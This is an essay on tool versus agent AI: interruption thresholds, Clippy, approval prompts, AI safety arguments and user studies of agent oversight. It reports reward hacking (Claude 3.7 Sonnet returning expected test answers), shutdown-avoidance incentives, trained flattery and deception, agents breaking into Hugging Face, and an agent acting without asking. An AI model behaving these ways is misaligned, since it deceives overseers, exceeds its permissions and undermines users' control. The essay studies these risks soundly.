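The arithmetic is simple, but nobody knows the values precisely. The 0.4 in the example is a guess, and the traveller might not be able to say how much worse an unwanted ticket is than an unnecessary question. Rough values may be good enough for a draft appointment, but they are riskier when the worst outcome is rare and severe, because the threshold then depends mostly on how bad the designer thinks that outcome is.

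The rule also needs an accurate estimate of p. If the agent estimates 0.97 for the ticket but is right only 90 per cent of the time, it will buy without asking, and the expected value will be 0.5, compared with 0.79 for asking. LookOut's training set shows how such errors can arise. Half of its messages concerned scheduling, but perhaps one in ten does in a real inbox. A classifier trained on the even split without correction for this difference would report 0.8 when the true probability was about 0.31. LookOut was, however, designed to keep learning from its user's own mail.

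Finally, the value of asking depends on the user reading the question, and there is evidence that users of current agents often stop reading approval prompts. Suppose the traveller approves one in five unwanted purchases without looking. Asking when she does not want the ticket is then worth −0.24 instead of 0.7, and the software should wait instead of asking if p is below about 0.76. Approval prompts are a poor safeguard when people click through them, and designers who assume that people read them will overestimate their value.

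### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Horvitz's earlier work on these questions reached the public as a cartoon paperclip, a form he had not recommended. The research began in 1993 as the Lumière project. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team first studied whether even human experts could tell when to help. The researchers gave people tasks in Microsoft Excel and told them that an experimental help system would make suggestions. The suggestions actually came from experts in another room, who watched the screen and typed advice.

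The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were typically uncertain, and their mistakes caused serious problems. People took bad advice seriously and began experimenting with the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as confirmation that they had guessed correctly, so they gave more advice of the same kind. With practice, they gave advice less often and phrased it conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do this, then...".

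The Lumière prototype for Excel covered about 40 problems. It looked for clues such as searching through several menus, pausing suddenly or undoing an action, and from these estimated what help the user needed and how likely she was to welcome it at that moment. It offered help only above a threshold she controlled. *Lumiere Project*, a later account by Horvitz, describes the control as a slider running from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The advice appeared in a small window that did not interrupt typing and went away with a short apology if she ignored it.

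Microsoft left much of the Lumière research out of the Office Assistant, which shipped in January 1997 with the paperclip Clippit, soon known as Clippy, as its default character. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Assistant covered thousands of goals in each program but considered only a few recent actions and kept no record of the user's skill. It used its probabilistic model only when someone asked for help, and fairly simple rules triggered the unsolicited tips. Horvitz recalls that when the researchers heard of this plan, they worried that the tips would distract people. The shipped product didn't use Lumière's method for deciding when to interrupt, so Clippy was not a test of that method.

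The most notorious rule, which Steven Sinofsky describes in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy*, concerned letters. Sinofsky worked on Office at the time. If someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, the Assistant said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Accepting opened a complicated series of options, most of which people never used. Sinofsky calls this "the mistake". In terms of Horvitz's rule, it confused the probability that someone was writing a letter with the probability that she wanted help. Typing "Dear Anna" makes the first almost certain but is little evidence of the second. She would also have lost very little if the Assistant had waited, since she could already write letters.

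Sinofsky and the researchers disagree about what to learn from the Office Assistant. The Microsoft researcher behind the probabilistic method told The Economist that Office had used too little of it. This hurt Sinofsky, who regarded the Assistant as just as much the researchers' work. He thinks the technology was inadequate for products with so many commands. Both sides give first-hand accounts and have an interest in the answer. Nobody shipped the full Lumière design, so it is hard to know whether it would have done better with millions of users.

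Early tests of the Assistant did not predict the reaction to it. Sinofsky remembers that people who tried it in focus groups were surprised and often praised it, though technical users often wanted to turn it off at once. Bill Gates mocked it as a clown throughout its development. In Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, Sinofsky says that the press almost universally panned it, though some customers wrote to say how much they loved it. Salon (1997) found it Orwellian that a program watched its user to anticipate her needs, an objection that better timing would not answer.

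Luke Swartz, then a Stanford student, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different characters for his thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*. He found that people's responses depended on a character's appearance, manners and label. He blamed both the concept and its execution, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*. Clippy's main fault was the letter prompt (one Harvard student told the newspaper that he had "learned how to write letters in grade two"), but it also did not let users feel in control and broke ordinary rules of etiquette.

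A separate experiment suggests that interruption alone was not the problem. In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko had 49 undergraduates edit a document in an unfamiliar program controlled only by key combinations. Some had a printed manual, some an animated assistant that answered questions, and some an assistant that also volunteered suggestions. A hidden person operated the assistant and could volunteer only five commands, once each, and only when the student was working inefficiently or the next step was obvious.

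Of the 15 students who received unsolicited suggestions, 12 liked them, and the group strongly agreed that the timing was right. Only four of the 18 whose assistant just answered questions thought they would want suggestions as well. All the students with an assistant knew Clippy, and their opinions of it were decidedly negative. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this experience put the answers-only group off suggestions. If so, people's stated preferences about proactive software partly reflect their worst experience with it. The suggestions did not make students measurably faster. Average times were 874 seconds with suggestions, 869 with answers only and 805 with the manual, and the differences were not statistically significant.

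### Can high automation and high control coexist?

Under Horvitz's rule, the software still either acts or leaves the decision to the user at any moment, so control passes back and forth between them. Ben Shneiderman later argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that this trade-off is often unnecessary. He blames Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for spreading the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, and admits that his own textbook repeated it. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and says that designers should often aim for a high level of both.

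One of his examples is the phone camera. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands, while the photographer previews the picture and decides what to include. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, she touches the person on the screen. This would have prevented the blurred photographs from the 1997 debate. Lifts and thermostats work similarly, in that people choose a floor or a temperature, see that the machine has registered their choice, and let it do the rest.

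Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A more automated machine could vary the dose using sensors, but sensors can't measure how much pain a patient feels. With a hand-held trigger, patients can give themselves more, though the device typically makes them wait six to ten minutes between doses and limits the total over one to four hours. His preferred design keeps the trigger and adds software that adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease, while a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of devices for problems. Here the machine limits what the patient can do, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement in bounded autonomy.

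Shneiderman places some tasks outside the corner of the chart where automation and human control are both high. Airbags and pacemakers must act before anyone could intervene, and people who play the piano or ride a bicycle mostly want to do it themselves. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's designers believed that an automatic system on the 737 MAX could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control can also kill, which is why trains have automatic speed limits on curves. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still applies the framework to both kinds of failure.

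Shneiderman developed the argument in his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*. According to *Book Review* (2022) from HFES, a professional society for human factors research, he prefers "supertools" to intelligent agents. He also wants control centres where people can see what automation is doing, and audit trails that let them retrace its steps after an error.

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, object that much of this control is supervision, which people do badly. They get bored, lose track of the situation and lose the skills they would need to take over. The driver of a highly automated car may have a few seconds to look up, understand the road and respond correctly. Explaining everything as it happens would overload her, while a later explanation would come too late to help her steer. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl see an inherent conflict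 between giving people control and making machines largely autonomous. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, which makes the trader's authority meaningless.

High automation and high control can coexist when the person and the machine decide different things, or when the person can undo what the machine has done. A photographer chooses the picture while the camera controls the lens, and she has time to correct what it does. Shneiderman says that managers with good logs can often repair the damage from the trading crashes. But if the person and the machine must make the same decision in the same half-second, as can happen in a self-driving car, one of them must have the final say. Shneiderman acknowledges that the field still needs objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, a designer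 can claim that almost any product combines high automation with high control.

### Plans, permissions and adaptive oversight in current agents

Coding agents, which read and edit a programmer's files and run commands, combine several of these ideas. Some show a plan before they change anything, so that the user can correct misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. Researchers have begun to test this arrangement experimentally. Permissions can also depend on the type of action, so that an agent reads files freely but asks before it runs a command. Such a permission resembles Horvitz's rule without the p, because it depends on how much harm a type of action could do, but not on whether the user wants this particular action.

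Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, tried to bring the probability p back into the decision rule. They first surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that slip past review, and twelve about losing their understanding of their own code. Yet eleven wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones, and two more wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened.

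Hedwig is a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks based on its user's past responses. A developer can set firm rules, such as never changing files in a certain folder, and a separate program enforces them whatever the language model does. For other actions, a statistical model uses 13 features to score each proposal, including the size of the change, its security implications and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. In a demonstration, Hedwig went ahead silently with actions that scored above 0.90. Between 0.20 and 0.90 it went ahead but flagged the action for later inspection, and below 0.20 it stopped to ask.

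These thresholds are very permissive if the score is read as the probability that the developer would approve. By Horvitz's arithmetic, acting at 0.20 instead of asking makes sense only if an unnecessary question is at least four times as bad as an unwanted edit. Shukla and colleagues argue the opposite, that a missed question does more harm than an extra one, which takes about two seconds to answer. Developers can reverse many edits, and Hedwig's firm rules and plan approvals catch some actions whatever their score. But Hedwig does not yet take reversibility into account, although reversibility moved the threshold for acting from 0.78 to 0.96 in the ticket example.

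Another weakness of learning from approvals is that a developer who approves everything without reading it teaches the system to ask less. Hedwig partly guards against this by also recording how carefully the developer reviews changes. It also addresses Shneiderman's old complaint that adaptive software is unpredictable. It explains why it is asking, and users can inspect what it has learned and withdraw trust from one part of a project.

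Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on two small programming tasks involving 11 file changes. They trained Hedwig on 20 invented decisions by either a cautious or a permissive developer, repeated three times, and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the changes and the permissive developer about none.

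For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked six times and caught all four changes. Claude Code asked twice and missed two of the changes, although its instructions told it to ask about changes of that kind. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The comparison left out Claude Code's built-in permission prompts, which appear whatever the user's preferences, and Hedwig, unlike Claude Code, had a history to learn from. Shukla and colleagues ran each condition only once. They have not yet done a user study, so we don't know whether programmers would tolerate Hedwig's extra questions or keep reading them.

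## Tool AI and agent AI in the argument about advanced systems

Shneiderman worried in 1997 that nobody would take responsibility for an agent's mistakes, but most of the mistakes he and Maes discussed were small, such as suggesting the wrong Web page. Over the following years a few researchers began to worry about software much more intelligent than its users. Such software might pursue a goal in ways nobody had foreseen, and people might be unable to stop it. Software that only gave advice seemed much safer, so the choice between tools and agents came to affect everyone's safety as well as the user's convenience.

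### A route planner for every problem

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for advice-only AI while he was co-executive director of GiveWell, which advises donors. He was deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the risks of superhuman AI. The institute expected such an AI to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and hoped to design a function with good results for people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback and that this one left no room for experiment.

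Karnofsky based his alternative, tool AI, on Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In his description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out A. A tool instead shows the user A, its probable results and other actions that score well. Nothing in this second step instructs the program to maximise anything, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He thought programmers could build even a very general AI this way, provided they could separate the calculation from the execution, as they could in nearly all existing software.

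He also answered some objections. If the tool needs more data, it can list what it would collect and why, and people can stop reviewing such requests once they have seen that the process works. A rival team that builds an agent to gain power is unlikely to slow down for the institute's safety theory either, so the remedy is security measures against reckless builders. A tool could also help researchers work out how to make an agent safe before anyone ran one.

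### Finding plans and explaining them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, thought most of the danger in this proposal was hidden in the first step. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) points out that Google Maps doesn't check every route, and on harder problems the search method matters even more. Computer scientists spent about 30 years developing the mathematics and programs to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. An AI that found better plans than people can would have to do original research of this kind and write its own code. It would already be powerful and hard to predict before it carried out any plan.

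Yudkowsky thought the second step was difficult too. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only with a search tree of billions of positions. Similarly, a planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could tell from the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted. The programmers might then have the planner choose explanations by how well they improve the user's beliefs. But the software would then be choosing its words for their effect on a person, which is a way of acting on the world. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner reports that he will certainly die soon. The patient kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

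This is a good argument against assuming that advice is harmless. The argument about checking is weaker, because people can often test a plan they don't understand. A laboratory can make the protein and see how it folds, and the traveller can confirm that an itinerary gets her to Los Angeles by noon without knowing how the software found it. Testing helps much less with plans that can be tried only once or take decades to show their effects, including some of the most important ones.

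Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders, all without a person approving each action. Shneiderman would have put the first two "below the table", but the trading programs make decisions that their owners care about. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, adds that a tool asked for a plan might recommend that it be allowed to act, because the AI is one of the person's resources and the best plan may be to use it that way.

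In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more from how developers train AI. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply decide that it will be a docile tool. Anthropic did not want Claude 3.7 Sonnet to cheat, for example, but the model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Karnofsky's separation of calculation from execution is hard to guarantee in such a system because no programmer wrote the two steps.

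### Do agents earn more and learn more?

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that even if developers could build safe tools, they would still end up building agents. He relies on an economic premise and a technical one, either of which could be true without the other. The economic premise is that agents are better at getting things done, partly because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step, so people who use them will outcompete people who don't. The technical premise is that systems that choose actions also learn better, so even a developer who only wanted good predictions would have a reason to build an agent.

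The technical premise depends on some data being much more informative than others. Suppose a learner must find the point on a scale from 0 to 1,000 where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". It needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to locate the point to within one unit. If it can choose its examples, it needs only ten, because it can test 500, then 250 or 750, and halve the remaining range each time. In general, the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. Real problems rarely divide so neatly, but Gwern gives several examples of the same advantage. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions not found in those games. A robot that learned only from random arm movements might never have a successful grip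 to learn from.

But Gwern counts many things as action, including choosing training examples and deciding which part of an image to examine. A program can do all of this and still be a tool for its user. AlphaGo, for example, could suggest moves to a human player. So the technical premise mainly supports training software by letting it act. Showing that the software must also act on a user's behalf requires a further argument.

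The way companies train current models partly supports Gwern's argument. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, describes the process in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). Models first learn to imitate an enormous amount of human text, which gives them most of their knowledge of the world. They then learn by trial and error to reason through problems, use software and please human raters. Gwern was right that trial and error would add important abilities, but he underestimated how much a model could learn from a fixed collection of text. Bengio adds that a model trained by trial and error goes on behaving as if rewards were still coming, so it may keep seeking goals even when its user only wants advice.

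The economic premise has held up better. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI all promoted agents in 2025, because users wanted them and investors were excited. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and work, observed in *Agency and Agents* (One Useful Thing, 2026) that AI companies want agents to run for long periods without human intervention. He sees a distorted illustration of this aim in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents planned, adjusted and coordinated without being told to, and companies would gladly pay for those abilities in ordinary work. All this shows strong pressure to build agents, but not that agents earn more on every task, since investors can be wrong and people still use tools such as maps and spreadsheets.

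In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research institute RAND, Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate the potential economic gain by simulating two economies from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive, while in the other it can replace them and copy itself. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and ended up three to nearly four times as large. A minority of runs with explosive growth raised these averages. The median difference was 2.6 points, which would make the economy with agents only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years.

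The model cannot show whether agents are worth their risks, because it assumes that developers have made them safe and that the transition costs little. It also assumes that the number of people limits growth in the economy with tools, so the result mostly follows from that assumption, as Sytsma acknowledges. Tools still did better in about 2 per cent of runs, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power. By his estimate, safety, stability and other benefits outside the model would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP to justify giving up agents until 2045. That is a large amount, but someone who took a serious risk of human extinction into account might well value the benefits that highly.

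### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought both sides paid too much attention to a single all-purpose machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together they could do everything a general AI could, including developing new services. AI could thus speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. For the traveller, one service might compare fares, another check her calendar and a third pay up to a fixed amount. None would need a lasting goal, such as keeping her travel costs down for years.

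As Gwern summarises it, Drexler expected narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says he assumes that concerns about dangerous agents are important. The same piece gives a good reason for worry, which is that anyone who can build capable and obedient AI can probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent. Even parts that are all bounded can form an agent together if a short program sends a goal to a planning service, passes the plan to services that carry it out and returns the results to the planner.

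Drexler's forecast of narrow systems has not held up well so far, since one general model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions. His idea of bounded tasks is closer to how coding agents work. An agent typically receives one job, calls separate programs to search files or run tests, and stops when it finishes.

### An AI that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that both stages of current training can produce goals that nobody intended. The first stage imitates human text, which is full of people trying to survive and get their way. The second uses trial and error, which rewards whatever earns approval, including flattery and deception. Almost any goal also gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Nobody yet knows how to specify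 goals well enough to rule this out, so Bengio and colleagues want to build a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and only explains what it observes and estimates probabilities. It could help scientists with research, help them design smarter AI more safely, and act as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if the action is too likely to do harm.

The training data would distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true". If many people write that the Earth is flat, the system should infer that they hold a false belief, not learn to repeat it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds the kind of mathematical argument that Yudkowsky had demanded from anyone proposing a safe planner. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, so training does not directly encourage it to manipulate people.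 To cause serious harm, it would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. In an invented example, if a disaster required 20 such errors and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 20 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰.

Real errors are not independent, but the actual theorem does not require them to be. It assumes that dangerous predictors start out rare and that training does not happen to favour them. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would infer from the same data, so it does not protect against hazards that cannot be inferred from those data. The paper sets requirements for sorting claims from facts but does not provide an algorithm for doing so.

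The most serious objection is that users can easily undo the restriction, as Bengio and colleagues admitted in 2025. Someone could ask the predictor which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. The proposal also gives up the kind of learning from consequences that Gwern considers so valuable. Bengio thinks his system might be more capable than current models because understanding causes should help it cope better with new situations, but nobody has trained such a system on a comparable scale. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), his organisation LawZero had raised about $35 million, whereas a frontier-scale model would cost billions. Critics worry that the system will arrive too late to matter.

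In the interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that he had stressed non-agentic AI too much in his presentations and now planned to build an agent from the predictor. The agent would estimate the probability that an action would safely achieve the user's goal, and choose actions accordingly. This restores the step that Karnofsky wanted to leave out. Bengio had already named safe agents as an eventual aim in *Introducing LawZero*. He believes that the agent can have the same kind of guarantees as the predictor, but LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the published argument does not cover agents built on top of the predictor.

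### Stopping short of full autonomy

A more modest restraint would allow agents but keep some control with people. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems on five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the program displays the model's output. At the next three, the model selects which branch of the program runs, then which software tools to use and with what inputs, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face, collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news and research, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values such as privacy, accuracy and safety.

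Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks grow as people give up control. An agent that can buy things from a bank account can also empty it, and one that writes its own code may get around limits that its developers set. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. But they found that some benefits also grow with autonomy, including efficiency and help for disabled users. Their case therefore depends on the last step up the scale of autonomy adding much more risk than benefit, which they support with examples but did not measure.

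Their definition of that last step is also unclear. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", and few people would defend such an agent. In their table, it only has to write and run code for a user, which coding agents now do every day, often inside a restricted environment and with approval prompts. Banning fully autonomous agents would remove some of the most popular current products under the table's definition, but would leave most products alone under the text's.

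I think the best reply is in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper. People often cannot specify every step in advance, and a driverless taxi would be useless if its passenger had to. The car must also avoid accidents faster than anyone could approve a manoeuvre. Mitchell and colleagues could accept this, because people keep some control over a taxi that drives itself within fixed limits and that its operator can withdraw from service. They do not appear to have changed their position since, and the incidents of 2026 have given them a better example than the missile warning.

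### The user's control and society's control

Shneiderman wanted tools mostly because he thought users should understand and direct their own work. Karnofsky, Bengio and Mitchell also want to protect people who never use the software. This second reason can apply in full even when a user cares little about the first. The traveller may be delighted to hand her bookings to an agent, even if millions of similar agents create risks for other people that none of their users would notice.

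Horvitz's threshold for acting without asking, H/(H + B), shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a wanted action benefits the user by 1 and an unwanted one harms her by 1. She should let the agent act when it is more than 50 per cent sure that she wants the action. If the unwanted action also harms other people by 9, the total harm is 10 and the threshold rises to about 91 per cent. A user who considers only her own interests will give the agent too much autonomy, and a company competing for her business has little reason to stop her.

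The two reasons can also favour different designs. A perfectly obedient tool would give someone planning a biological attack the full user control that Shneiderman wants, but leave society with no control over the tool's use. Bengio's guardrail would block the answer, overriding the user to protect other people. People who tell pollsters that AI should remain a tool may want to make their own decisions, or they may want limits on what others can do with it.

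Bengio now thinks that people who use AI to seize power may be a greater danger than AI that escapes control, partly because he sees a technical solution to the problem of control. A system that always obeys its operator would be very useful to a dictator. He therefore wants a coalition of countries to develop advanced AI under shared rules, so that no single company or government controls it.

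## Experiments on trust, control and skill

Shneiderman and Maes both made claims about how people behave around automation. Researchers had already studied some of this behaviour in airline pilots. Later experiments studied people making forecasts, people using language-model agents, and programmers and doctors working with AI.

### Pilots and forecasters

By the 1990s, airline pilots spent much of a flight giving instructions to a computer and watching what it did. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), Nadine Sarter and David Woods documented how cockpit automation surprised and confused crews by taking correct actions they had not expected, which researchers call automation surprise. An autopilot follows different rules in different modes, and it can change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft nears a chosen altitude. A pilot who misses the change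 will expect the wrong thing next. Making the automation more accurate doesn't solve this problem, because its actions were already correct. The traveller with the cancelled flight would experience a mild version of this if she found that her agent had cancelled her first night's hotel, and she realised only later that her new flight landed the next morning.

Statistical algorithms usually forecast better than people do, yet people often refuse to use them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, then at the University of Pennsylvania, called this algorithm aversion. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, the researchers explain that people will readily choose an algorithm before they have seen it work. Once they have practiced with it and seen it make mistakes, they no longer want it, even though their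 own mistakes are larger or more frequent. A thesis abstract quoted in *Overcoming algorithm aversion (by making it protean)* reports that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after the same mistake.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a remedy in three studies, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants, who had a financial incentive to forecast accurately, chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. Some could adjust the algorithm's forecasts and others could not. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. This held even when the researchers severely restricted the adjustments, and allowing larger ones made little further difference.

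So a little control can make people much more willing to use an algorithm. This improved accuracy in these studies because the algorithm was more accurate than the participants. A designer could presumably get people to use a bad algorithm by giving them the same small amount of control, so people's willingness to use an algorithm is little evidence that their control has much effect on the result.

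People are also not always averse to algorithms. In the six experiments of *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when people weighed the algorithm against their own judgement, and among experienced forecasters. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if people mostly resist algorithms that they have seen fail or that would replace their own judgement. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists several causes of aversion, starting with a desire for agency, which more accurate software would not remove.

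### Checking an agent's plan

Adjusting a forecast means changing one number, but an agent may take many steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether control over those steps helps people tell good work from bad. In the study, 248 people from an online research platform used an agent for six everyday tasks. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, first wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into an action. The actions were simulated, and no real money changed hands.

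He and colleagues independently varied participants' control over the agent's plan and over its actions. About half the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the others had to accept it. About half could check each action as it came up and correct or replace it, while for the others the agent carried out every action automatically. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants earned a five-pence bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result. Three of the agent's six original plans had flaws. The table gives the percentage of correct results in each group.

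| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Checks actions | Edits plan | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Set an alarm | Sound | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book flights | Sound | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
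| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Involvement made no consistent difference overall, and it did not calibrate trust. Participants answered yes or no when asked if they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and He and colleagues counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. In all four groups, an average of about 50 per cent of answers were calibrated, the score of someone who trusted all six original plans. Among participants who could not edit the plans, about 87 per cent on average trusted the sound ones and about 87 per cent the flawed ones.

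The flawed plans looked convincing because they were neatly numbered and logically ordered, and covered most of what the task required. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule, and people who could edit the plan needed only to split the step in two, but few did so successfully. One participant found planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

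He and colleagues set a strict standard for plans, which makes participants look more gullible than they were. The plan for paying the credit card bill counted as flawed, but the agent still paid the bill correctly 78 per cent of the time, so trusting that plan was fairly reasonable. The plan for the Japan trip was sound, but the agent usually then chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Reading the plan carefully would not have revealed this error, because it came later.

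Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but they often damaged plans that had been fine. The alarm plan, for example, fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Checking actions was more useful, at least for the trip to Japan, where people could see that the itinerary was wrong and reject it. Involvement in both stages was mentally demanding and lowered people's confidence, but not specifically in the flawed plans, where lower confidence would have been an improvement. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were, if anything, slightly worse at judging whether a task had succeeded.

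Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind than GPT-3.5-turbo, so they need less correction, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Participants in the experiment also could not return to the plan once the agent had started, which real users often can. The three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier were also the three with flawed plans, so the results can't show whether people check a plan more carefully when more is at stake.

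### Acting without asking

A study by He and colleagues examined whether people notice when an agent is about to go wrong. Pochampally and colleagues also looked at how people react when an agent does a task well but does not ask first. They had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can edit files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The documents were invented, and the emails went to a test account. After each task, the students answered seven questions on scales from 1 to 5, including how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

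| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

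The students trusted the agent least with the email, and they wanted to approve it significantly more than any other task. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Yet most thought the email was adequate or good. One student said it was risky to let the agent send an unchecked email, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided".

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user is unhappy that an agent did something she would not have authorised, even though the result was good. Unlike in automation surprise, she understands what the agent did. A milder case arose in the scheduling task, when the agent answered but also saved a file to the student's folder. Eight students found this surprising, and one complained that the agent had not mentioned it.

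The email may have been authorised, since the written task was to draft and send it. One student admitted she had told the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Horvitz's rule helps explain why. The agent could be almost certain that the student wanted an email sent, but much less certain that she wanted this email sent, because she had not seen the wording yet. Users can't settle in advance the details they discover only when they read the draft.

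Pochampally and colleagues argue that the students wanted approval because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect. They point to the submission check, where the stakes were highest but students wanted approval least. But in that task the agent only identified the right file, and the student would still have had to submit it, so there was no high-stakes action to approve. The comparison shows that people may not want to approve advice even when a lot depends on it, but it can't show how they would feel about an agent that submitted the assignment itself. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, and that separating these would take an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility independently.

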